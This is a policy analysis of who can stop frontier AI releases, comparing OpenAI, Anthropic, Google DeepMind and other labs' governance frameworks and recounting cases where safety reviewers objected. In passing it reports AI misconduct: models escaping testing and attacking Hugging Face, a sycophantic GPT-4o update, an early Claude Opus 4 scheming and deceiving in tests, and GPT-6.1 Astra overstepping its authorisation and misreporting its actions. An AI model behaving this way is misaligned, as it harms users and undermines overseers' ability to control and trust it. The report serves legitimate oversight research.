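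The fourth premise has the least evidence, since even Berg's study doesn't compare a veto with advice. The premise is also awkward because executives who take advice seriously will rarely make a veto necessary, while those who ignore it can appoint a reviewer who never refuses. JPMorgan's model reviewers were supposed to have the power to reject the trading model in 2012, but they approved it in a hurry. So a veto is most useful when someone other than the executive chooses the reviewer and protects her job.

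The fifth premise depends on how often she is wrong. Suppose that five of every hundred planned releases have a serious defect, and that an executive deciding alone would stop two of the five. The reviewer would stop 70 percent of the other three, or 2.1 on average. She would also wrongly stop 10 percent of the 95 sound releases, or 9.5. Take the earlier invented costs of $10 million for a delay and $500 million for the harm, and assume that one serious defect in ten actually leads to harm:

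harm prevented: 2.1 × 0.1 × $500 million = $105 million

cost of delays: (2.1 + 9.5) × $10 million = $116 million

Here the veto costs slightly more than it saves. If the reviewer wrongly stopped only 5 percent of sound releases, the delays would cost $68.5 million and the veto would be worth having. A possible harm of $5 billion would also justify it, even with many more false alarms. The case for a veto is therefore much stronger when it covers a few extreme dangers than when it covers every release.

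### What a veto can cost

A needless block does less damage if it is short. The company can require a reviewer who refuses a release to say what evidence would change her mind, and have a second reviewer look at the refusal within a few days. Otherwise a vague worry could delay a useful product for months, and some of the harm would fall on people who would have benefited from it.

A veto may also make builders less careful, because they expect the reviewer to catch their mistakes. Berg cites experiments by Falk and Kosfeld which suggest that people make less effort when they see monitoring as control. In research by Brown and colleagues, which he also cites, loan officers responded to risk controls by inflating their own impressions of borrowers. At the bank Berg studied, any such effects were evidently smaller than the benefit. But the bank paid its loan officers for volume, so they had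 never been very careful about risk, and the veto may not have made them much less careful. The effect could be larger for AI developers, who may be more careful to begin with. One precaution is to require the head of the release team to state in writing that the model is fit for release before the reviewer sees it, and to hold him to that statement even if the reviewer approves the model.

A reviewer may also hold back her veto in case a later release is worse. Suppose she believes she can refuse only one of the year's four releases without losing her standing in the company. Each release's harm is equally likely to be any score from 0 to 100, and she learns the score only when that release comes up. If she still has her veto at the fourth release, using it will prevent 50 points of harm on average, so she should use it at the third only on a score above 50. The same reasoning, applied backwards,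 sets the threshold at 62.5 for the second release and about 70 for the first. She would therefore let through a first release that scores 65, even though she thinks it is harmful and has the formal power to stop it.

Risk managers at Berg's bank could refuse an application without causing a crisis, because they refused about one in five and everybody expected it. A laboratory doesn't have thousands of releases to review, but it can give its reviewer smaller powers to use more often. If the reviewer routinely limits the number of early users or holds back one feature, restrictions become an ordinary part of a launch, and she can act on a concern without causing a crisis.

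The release team can also avoid a veto by disguising a release, for example by describing a new model as a minor update or offering it to fifty large customers as a "preview". Loan officers at the bank Berg studied similarly changed figures they had entered so that an application no longer needed a risk manager. Berg could see this because the bank's systems kept the original entries. When he allowed for it, his estimate of how much risk managers reduced the default rate fell from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points. In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl examined loans that depended on such figures alone. They found that officers repeatedly tried to get an application over the cut-off, and that loans that took more attempts were more likely to default.

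This suggests that a laboratory should record how the release team first described a model, and look more closely whenever a later change removes the need for review. It should also define exemptions by facts that someone else can check. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) describes a lighter, voluntary alternative to Appendix B that the NRC has proposed. It would apply only to later copies of a plant, and only if their safety equipment was the same as the first one's. The committee thought the alternative adequate and suggested that the NRC reconsider limiting it to copies.

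A laboratory could similarly exempt a release if the model and its safeguards had not changed since the last review. But it should be wary of exempting a model that has had even a little extra training. Further training can change behaviour that the developers did not intend to change, so the new version may differ from the old one more than a second reactor differs from the first.

### Leaving the decision with an executive

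The main alternative to a veto is to have one named executive decide after hearing the reviewer's advice. A release affects more than safety, and a reviewer is poorly placed to judge how a delay would affect the company's finances or hospitals waiting for the product. Having one person decide also makes it clear who is to blame if something goes wrong. When a release needs two approvals, the executive can say that he relied on the reviewer, and the reviewer can say that she only checked what the executive asked her to check.

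Advice may also be franker when it doesn't automatically stop a launch. A reviewer who thinks there is a 5 percent chance of serious harm can say so and let someone else decide whether that is too much. If her estimate would block the launch and cost the company $10 million, colleagues will press her to lower it, and she may start lowering it herself.

These are good reasons to leave most releases to an executive. They are weaker when the harm would fall mainly on outsiders or appear years later, because the executive may never face consequences for a bad decision. Accountability also means little if the company holds executives responsible for late launches every quarter but almost never for dangerous ones.

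### Overrides that go to the board

A company can let the reviewer stop a release and let the executive override her only if he justifies it to the board. He can still act on facts outside her remit, but he has to write down why he thinks she is wrong, or why the release is worth the risk, and the directors can compare his reasons with her report. She should attend the board's discussion to answer questions, since the directors may otherwise hear her objection only in his words.

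Requiring an executive to explain to the directors why he overrode a reviewer will probably discourage poorly justified overrides more than well-justified ones, because an executive with a good reason loses only a few hours explaining it. The requirement does little if the directors always agree with him. The number of overrides gives them some idea of whether the requirement is working. If he overrides the reviewer at almost every launch, her sign-off is only advice in practice. If he never does, she may be persuasive, or she may object only when she already knows he agrees.

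Whether the board decides before or after a release should depend on whether the company can reverse it. If the model runs on the company's own computers, the executive could release it to a limited group and explain the decision to the board within a week. Access would end automatically unless the board confirmed the decision. If the executive wants to publish the weights, the board has to decide first.

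## Who can stop a release under the laboratories' written rules

The large AI laboratories' published rules mostly leave release decisions to executives, and some let directors reverse them. None of the laboratories seems to give its internal reviewers a veto that only the board can override. They differ considerably in who picks the reviewers, whether anyone above the chief executive hears about a disagreement, and how much outsiders learn afterwards.

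The same five questions apply to each company: who reviews a model, who appoints and pays the reviewers, who decides on release, who can overrule that decision, and what the company discloses. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists accountability as an element these policies share and describes it as an intention to set up internal and external oversight. A company could have that intention without having answered any of the five questions.

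### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers the dangers of biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It applies only to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The reviewers are a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from different parts of the company.

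Staff first run automated tests on a model and send the group the results in a Capabilities Report. The group then either asks for deeper tests or judges whether the model has reached the High threshold or the Critical threshold, which marks more dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the High threshold for biology, for example, if it would meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create a known biological threat.

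If the model has reached a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways the harm could occur, the evidence that each safeguard works, and the residual risk. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI wants the group to keep its demands as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

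When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the group decides, a power that many reviewers lack. A release team therefore can't exempt a new model just by calling it a minor update, although someone still has to raise the question with the group. OpenAI also presumes that a model fine-tuned from one below the High threshold needs no new safeguards, unless there is reason to suspect a significant jump in ability.

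The group makes recommendations about the release to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a person he designates, who makes the final decision and can accept any residual risk. Leadership also appoints the group's members for renewable one-year terms and chooses its chair. The chair settles any question on which the group needs a final answer.

OpenAI uses short terms to mix continuity with fresh perspectives, and turnover may also keep reviewers from growing too close to the builders. But a member who opposes an important release could be off the group about a year later without being dismissed. A single three-year term with no reappointment would also bring in new people, and would give members less reason to please the person who appoints them.

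OpenAI added a clause clarifying that leadership can decide without the group taking part, so that the group cannot "filibuster". A deadline for the group would have prevented stalling and kept the review mandatory. The clause lets leadership proceed without the group's review even when the group is late only because the release team delivered its reports late. In that case, the framework would still forbid releasing a model with High capability until its safeguards were sufficient, but leadership alone would judge whether they were.

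### The board committee

OpenAI's directors have the clearest power to stop the chief executive. Under the framework, the board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course of action.

The committee's position became more secure in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the change on certain conditions, including that the committee stay with the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company. The committee can order safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's. On safety questions, the company's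 directors must consider only the company's mission.

On paper, this is a strong veto. The committee has some financial interest, because the foundation owned about a quarter of the company at the time of the agreement. But the committee's chair does not work for the chief executive.

The committee may not hear about a dispute in time to stop a release. OpenAI promised it "visibility into processes", but the framework doesn't require anyone to tell the committee that leadership has rejected the advisory group's recommendation, and it sets no waiting period in which the committee could act. If the directors learn of the disagreement a week after launch, they may be able to withdraw the model, unless OpenAI has published its weights.

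Employees can notice an override more easily than the public can. They can ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, subject to limits for highly sensitive information. For major releases, the company publishes the scope of its tests, the results in each category and its reasons for releasing the model, with redactions it considers necessary. It doesn't commit to publishing the group's recommendation, so outsiders can't count how often leadership overrules the group.

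### A second OpenAI framework, with a lower threshold for harm

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how the company meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The framework defines a risk as serious if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A model that might help someone kill 200 people would fall under this framework, but the harm would be too small to count as severe under the older one.

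The lower threshold did not come with a new decision-maker. Section 6 mostly lists which OpenAI subsidiary is responsible for complying with which law, and it refers readers back to the appendix containing the filibuster clause for details of how the company governs deployment. The main addition is that the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for EU purposes. OpenAI also commits to recording why it finds a model's risks acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. This record could help a reviewer later because it commits the company to checkable conditions.

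The two frameworks also differ in who can change the rules. The advisory group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework, but leadership makes the decision, as it does for releases. An executive who finds a threshold inconvenient could therefore lower the safeguards it triggers. Material changes to the newer framework go to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board "for oversight", and the company publishes its justification for them within 30 days.

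The Preparedness Framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards, without revising the framework, if a competitor releases an equally dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing the safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. These limits are sensible, but the framework doesn't require anyone outside management to agree that OpenAI has met them.

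### A veto over training runs

OpenAI's rules for training a model give its safety staff more power than its rules for releasing one. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that the company should require structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The documentation is meant to resemble the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power, which are organised arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough.

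According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another team member then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately. The training team must reply. The documents go to senior leaders, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. The Safety and Security Committee can see the safety case, and auditors are supposed to get enough access to check it. OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them.

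The dissent report is probably the most useful part, because it makes finding faults someone's job. Its independence will depend on who writes it, since a colleague who shares a manager with the training team has the same reasons to be lenient as any other reviewer in that position.

The vetoes are less independent than they look, because the research executive and the chief scientist both have strong reasons to want the run to continue. The head of safety is the most likely to object, and she can stop a run on her own. However, nothing in the Preparedness Framework lets her block the sale of the finished model on her own. Stopping a model's training does keep it from reaching customers, but this limit on her power is odd because some defects show up only in the finished product.

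OpenAI has also changed its rules for uncertain cases. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that page the safety, security and research teams when a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary. If the teams can't confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity. Under the September guidelines, a run stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. These rules stop a training run when staff are unsure or don't respond, whereas under the filibuster clause a release can go ahead without an advisory group's response.

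In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards in three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI can stop a model's output in research jobs within 35 seconds of an instruction. That is fast enough to help in an emergency if the person who notices the problem is allowed to give the instruction.

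### Where OpenAI's safety staff report

Under the Preparedness Framework, the advisory group works "in partnership with the safety organization leader", so it matters whom that leader reports to. In July 2026, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported that an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over the role. If so, the people who build models and the people who check them have the same boss.

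OpenAI divided its preparedness team's work on catastrophic risks among existing teams, but denied press reports that it had disbanded the team. A spokesperson told Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026) that the research leads for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Jain could combine their work into one assessment of catastrophic risk, but she would do so while also being responsible for the rest of the company's safety work.

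Reviewers also need to know what they could be dismissed for. In October 2026 three safety employees whom OpenAI had just dismissed wrote to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a body called the Mission Advisory Council, as the people responsible for overseeing safety. In the letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni asked the company to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They believed they had stayed within the norms of the time, and wrote that OpenAI had been developing some of the relevant policies as events unfolded. Of the two bodies whose powers the frameworks describe, only the committee is outside management. The advisory group's members are appointed by the leadership they would have to confront.

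### Anthropic's two signatures and the Trust

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on releases. If both have to agree, the officer holds a veto. How independent that veto is depends on who holds the job. In 2024 Anthropic gave it to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer. He knows the models well and has the standing to refuse his colleagues. But he also helps lead the work he is judging and has a founder's stake in the company, so he isn't independent in any sense that matters for a reviewer.

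Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the decision after it has been made. The exception involves marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what competitors' models already make possible. Under the version of the policy that took effect in February 2026, the board and the Trust must both approve if Anthropic goes ahead partly because the marginal risk is low, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. This is a better rule than OpenAI's for the same situation, because executives who are behind schedule will be tempted to argue that competitors are doing it anyway, and Anthropic's rule makes them persuade people who have less to gain from going ahead.

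Under the same version, Anthropic can report that the risk from the AI industry as a whole is unacceptably high and still proceed. GovAI treats this as a way for the company to signal danger publicly. It also means that even if a reviewer convinced everyone at the company that the situation was too dangerous, the release would go ahead, because the policy's test is narrower and concerns Anthropic's own contribution to the risk.

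Anthropic's disclosures are unusually full. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) breaks its argument into numbered claims, many with a stated likelihood, so a reader can disagree with one step without rejecting the whole. It also has sections on its limitations and on unreleased models. The report includes a review of the risk assessment written by Claude, Anthropic's AI. This review may catch mistakes, but it isn't independent, because Anthropic trained Claude and the assessment is about Claude models.

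The trustees could also disagree publicly with a decision in the Trust's commentary, which appears at the end of Anthropic's yearly public benefit report (Anthropic, 2026). For staff, Anthropic lists an emergency alert system and a forum for general safety concerns, alongside the anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the policy.

Anthropic revises its policy often. Version 3.4, which Anthropic lists as current, took effect in July 2026, less than five months after version 3.0. The company publishes marked-up comparisons, so outsiders can see what changed. Frequent revision isn't necessarily bad, and one of these updates gave the Trust its power over the choice of outside reviewers. But because rules can change within months, reviewers should check that the ones they rely on are still in the policy.

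### Google DeepMind and the others

The remaining companies have published less about who may stop a release. They also revise their documents, so the details here come from the 2025 versions.

Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, the company would draw up a response plan when a model reached an alert threshold, a test result suggesting that a dangerous ability might be near. A governance body would then approve the plan. The framework gave three examples of such bodies: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. It joined them with "and/or", so a reader can't tell which council had to agree or what would happen if two of them disagreed. It also didn't explain who sits on them. These gaps make the Future of Life Institute's request for clear decision-making authority at the company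 understandable.

Microsoft's framework was clearer about who made the decision. Staff sent their assessment and a recommendation to the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, who made the final decision. The recommendation had to argue that the benefits of releasing the model outweighed the residual risk. At Meta, a leadership team heard from the research and product teams and, where needed, reviewers from other disciplines. It could then approve the release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Amazon also left the decision to senior leadership.

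In a February 2025 draft, xAI planned to appoint an owner for each main risk, who would be responsible for reducing it. This role belongs to the first line of defence, and someone who builds the safeguards is poorly placed to judge whether they are good enough.

The Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. The signatories promised to develop internal governance frameworks and to assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to carry them out. The commitments don't specify who should be able to stop a release.

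### Why executives keep the decision

The companies rarely explain why an executive should make the final decision. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains no argument for it. But the framework says OpenAI wants to "unlock" the benefits of AI as well as prevent harm, asks reviewers to disrupt as little as possible, and makes sure they can't stall. OpenAI was evidently worried that reviewers would hold up useful products for weak reasons.

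Microsoft's test suggests a better reason, which is that an executive can weigh a release's benefits better than a safety reviewer can. That argument is weakest for the extreme harms these frameworks mostly address, because those harms would fall largely on people outside the company.

Anthropic seems to leave the decision with executives and make them explain it. When it introduced version 3.0, it described some of the new measures as ways to increase "the transparency and accountability" of its decision-making. Publishing the reasoning puts pressure on an executive who cares about the company's reputation, but most of that pressure comes after the release.

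### Reviewers' pay

Neither of OpenAI's frameworks contains a rule on what reviewers earn, whether they may hold shares, or who sets their bonuses. The members of its advisory group are company leaders, and most of them probably have a financial stake in a successful launch. Anthropic's rules on financial interests are strict, but they apply to outside reviewers of its Risk Reports, who are the people least likely to own its shares.

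OpenAI's training guidelines contain the nearest thing to a pay rule. As 卜 describes them, the senior leader in charge of a training run is directly responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in performance assessments. This is a sensible way to make builders more careful, but it doesn't reward the person who writes the dissent report. Her manager decides whether to reward her for a good one.

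The companies may well have pay policies that they don't publish. But a bank regulator would have asked for such policies in 2011. To judge whether a laboratory's reviewers can object without losing pay, an outsider needs those policies more than another description of its tests.

### Models that only employees use

Most of these rules take effect when a company is about to give a model to customers. By then, its own staff may already be using the model, sometimes with access to research systems that no customer would get. A model can also do damage before release. Constantin recounts that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped during testing and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

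OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers agents used only inside the company if they are a substantial advance in capability. It requires safeguards against misbehaving models before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability. The newer framework covers internal use only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model will get around human oversight.

The rule for Critical capability seems stricter, since OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. But because the safeguards need only be specified, the company can end the halt by writing the standard itself. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026, after determining that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, it was still promising to revise the framework. It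 had, however, paused much of the work on Astra and tightened security on the rest. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, the first at that level.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic also conducts a review before internal deployment. Its August 2026 Risk Report concludes that a catastrophe caused by misalignment that Anthropic knows about, or that appears only in particular circumstances, is less likely to come from customers' use than from use inside the company. If that is right, a reviewer whose authority begins at release can act only after the most dangerous period for this kind of harm has started.

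### The rules compared

| | Who reviews | Who appoints the reviewers | Who decides | Who can overrule | What outsiders learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, releases | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership, for one-year terms | Chief executive or a delegate | The board; its safety committee can halt a release | Test results and reasons for major releases, but not necessarily the group's advice |
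| OpenAI, training runs | Author of a dissent report, then senior leaders | Senior leaders review by virtue of their posts | Senior leaders, each with a veto | Any one of them can stop the run; the safety committee can see the safety case | Findings of investigations into serious incidents |
| Anthropic | Internal experts and commenting staff; outside reviewers for some Risk Reports | The Trust approves the choice of outside reviewers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust must approve if the case rests partly on marginal risk | Risk Reports, with redactions, and marked-up policy changes |
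| Google DeepMind (2025) | One or more internal councils | Not specified | "Appropriate" governance bodies | Not specified | The company aims to tell governments about serious unmitigated risks |
| Microsoft, Meta and Amazon (2025) | Internal staff, with other experts in some cases | Not specified | Senior executives or their delegates | Not specified | Varies by company |

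## What happened when reviewers objected

Executives who make the final decision on a release may still listen to their reviewers. Outsiders can rarely tell whether they do, because the companies publish very little about their internal disagreements. Most of the public evidence comes from former employees, journalists' unnamed sources and the companies' own accounts, and most of it concerns OpenAI.

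A cancelled release is weak evidence of a reviewer's power, because the company might have cancelled it without the objection. The decision-maker may already have lost interest in the product, perhaps because it cost too much to run, and used the safety objection as a respectable reason to drop it.

Public cases can also make reviewers seem less effective than they are, because most are disputes that went badly. When a reviewer mentions a problem to a builder and the builder fixes it the same day, nobody writes down an objection and no journalist hears about it.

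The sources are also biased. Someone who resigns in protest may have a grievance and may have seen only part of a decision. A company defending itself has customers, investors and courts to think about. Either side is more believable when it admits something that hurts its own case.

### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft uses OpenAI's models in its own products, and the two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve important releases. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early form of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India. Nobody had asked the board to review the test beforehand.

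Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to the New York Times in June 2024. By his account, the joint board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, but later confirmed that it had and that the board had not reviewed it in advance. The company had no reason to invent the missed review, so that part is well established. The claim that the board then did nothing rests more on Kokotajlo's word. He had refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million.

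The journalist Keach Hagey reported two other episodes in the Wall Street Journal in March 2025. In the winter of 2022, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the company's directors that the joint board had approved three changes to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one of them. The following year, Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that OpenAI's lawyers thought GPT-4 Turbo did not need the joint board's review. When she asked the company's top lawyer, he did not know where Altman had got that impression.

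OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he was back within days. The following March, the company said a law firm's review had found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety. That finding concerns the directors' motives and does not establish whether the approvals existed.

In each of these episodes, the dispute was over whether a release had gone to the joint board, or needed to. Nobody overruled the board. Toner settled one dispute by asking to see a document, which any director could do before any launch.

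### Google's reviewers and Bard

In March 2023 two Google reviewers assessed Bard, the chatbot Google was about to release in answer to ChatGPT. They thought it could produce inaccurate and dangerous statements and recommended blocking the launch, according to two people who spoke to the New York Times. The reviewers gave their assessment to the head of their group, who removed the recommendation and played down the risks, the newspaper's sources said. Google launched Bard that month as a limited experiment.

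The head of the group gave the newspaper a different account. She said that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead. She also said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added some risks the reviewers had missed.

In both accounts, she changed the document. If the recommendation to block was gone by the time senior executives read the document, they could have approved the launch without knowing they were overriding anyone. In that case, an outsider counting overrides would have found none.

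This happened shortly before Google merged its main AI research groups into Google DeepMind. There seems to be no comparable public account of a reviewer at Google DeepMind trying to stop a release. This could mean that its reviewers have been satisfied with the releases, have been ineffective, or have kept their objections private.

### Shortened testing at OpenAI

OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model in May 2024. In July, The Washington Post reported that safety staff had been under pressure to finish testing it in about a week. The company had sent invitations to the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release, and one unnamed employee said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of its preparedness team told the newspaper that the team had done the tests but did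 not want to work that way again.

Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned the same week as the launch. He had long disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities. He complained that safety had come second to products (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI's leaders answered that they were unsure when future models would meet their safety bar, and that it was "ok if that pushes out release timelines" (Axios, 2024, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*).

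In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's staff and outside testers now had days for work that had once taken months. Some testers had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI was about to release. They had been given six months with GPT-4, and one GPT-4 tester said that some of the model's dangerous abilities were found only after two months. Former staff also objected that OpenAI sometimes tested an earlier version of a model than the one it released.

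OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster, and that the versions it tested were basically identical to those it released. The first point is reasonable, since a computer can do overnight what would take a person weeks. But automated tests only check for abilities that somebody has thought of, and those that take two months to find are probably ones that nobody knew to test for.

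These complaints are about time, and neither newspaper described a specific defect that a reviewer reported and an executive dismissed, so they are hard to assess. A reviewer who has a week may find nothing and sincerely approve the model, and the company can then correctly say that nobody objected. To tell whether the deadline did any harm, an outsider would need to know which tests the reviewers had wanted to run and whether they asked for more time.

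### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses. In early May, the company explained how this had happened.

Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them had specifically reported sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The standard tests looked good, and in an A/B test, where some users got the new version and others kept the old one, users seemed to like the new version. OpenAI launched it based on those results, and later wrote that this was the wrong call.

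The A/B test was very unlikely to reveal the model's sycophancy, because people often enjoy flattery. OpenAI thought it had made the sycophancy worse by training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been holding it back. The A/B test then measured something close to what the training had rewarded.

A New York Times investigation in November 2025 gave a more specific account of the warning, reporting that the team responsible for the model's behaviour had found the new version too eager to flatter users and keep them talking. In the A/B test, users had been more likely to come back to the new version, and the company chose the one that did better on its metrics. Neither account makes clear which executive made the decision.

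OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after finishing the rollout. It promised to treat deception, unreliability and bad personality traits as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results were good, and to have someone explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each release. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy and to let some users try new versions early.

This is the closest public example to a clear case of a laboratory releasing a model despite its reviewers' doubts, and OpenAI's admission makes it credible. But the testers do not seem to have asked the company to stop. An executive comparing a tester's feeling with a chart of user preferences will usually trust the chart. The new rules should help, because a tester who has only a bad feeling about a model can now cite a rule that makes that feeling relevant.

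### Delays that may or may not show a reviewer's power

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI twice postponed the release of an open-weight model. Altman announced the second delay in July, days before the planned launch, writing that the company needed time to "run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas", as quoted in PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025). He did not say who had asked for the tests. OpenAI released the model in August, after its Safety Advisory Group reviewed versions that staff had deliberately trained to be dangerous and concluded that even those did not reach the High threshold. The company evidently wanted to publish, and a delay so close to the launch must have been embarrassing, so somebody's concern probably changed the schedule, though it is less clear that anyone could have prevented the release.

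In May 2025, Anthropic published a blunter objection from Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception. An early version of Claude Opus 4 had schemed and deceived so often in Apollo's tests that Apollo advised against releasing it, even inside Anthropic. Anthropic kept training the model and reported that the released version behaved much better. The advice is public only because Anthropic included it in its report on the model, which is to its credit. The advice may have led to a better model, but because companies don't usually plan to sell early versions, it didn't test whether Anthropic would have cancelled a launch at a reviewer's request.

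OpenAI's planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT would have allowed erotic conversations. Employees and outside advisers warned that it could harm users' mental health, and one said it could become a "suicide coach". The system for keeping children out also made too many mistakes. OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely in March 2026. *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026) describes the decision as also part of a move towards business customers and coding tools. Although the reviewers had a good argument, it is harder in this case to tell how much it influenced the decision, because the company also had a commercial reason to drop the feature.

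Tech Brew (2026) summarised a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, in early January over an allegation of sexual discrimination, which she denied. She had opposed adult mode and raised concerns about safeguards against child exploitation. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Outsiders cannot verify this, but colleagues who noticed the timing may have become more careful about objecting, whatever the reason for her dismissal.

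The largest delay came in August 2026, when OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra and expanded its testing because the model might receive a Critical rating for cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the company said from the start that it would eventually release the model.

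OpenAI did so on September 3. It began with a limited set of organisations, promised paying ChatGPT customers access within days, and kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared this with Anthropic's restricted release of its model Mythos.

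Astra is a good example of a restriction on use. The tests led to about a month of extra work, tighter security and a narrower first release. OpenAI also introduced an alignment evaluation that a model like Astra has to pass before staff can use it. Most written rules cover this stage badly. It is still unclear how much of this came from reviewers. Executives might have slowed Astra down without pressure from them, because OpenAI's framework already required stronger safeguards for a model at the Critical level and the company was under scrutiny over July's attack on Hugging Face.

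### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. The model was meant to appear in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and handle more complex tasks with less human help. On September 28, the company confirmed that it would not release the model.

OpenAI's researchers had found problems during internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. According to Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026), one tested whether the model stayed within what it was authorised to do, and the other tested whether it reported its actions accurately. These faults are worse together, because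 a model that oversteps its instructions is easier to correct if it reports accurately what it did.

It is not publicly known who made the decision. Press reports attribute it to OpenAI and quote Jain on the reasons, but she may not have made it herself. She had been interim head only since July, when Gizmodo reported her appointment. The Preparedness Framework would normally leave the decision to the chief executive or a delegate, but it covers only a few specific dangers, so a general tendency to deceive might not have gone through that process. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI adopted a rule that made deception a reason to block a launch. That rule fits this case better, but there is no public evidence that anyone invoked it.

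No public account seems to describe anyone arguing for release. If everyone agreed with the reviewers, their authority was never really tested. If a product executive argued for release and was overruled, the case would be much stronger evidence of the reviewers' influence, and OpenAI would have a reason not to disclose the disagreement.

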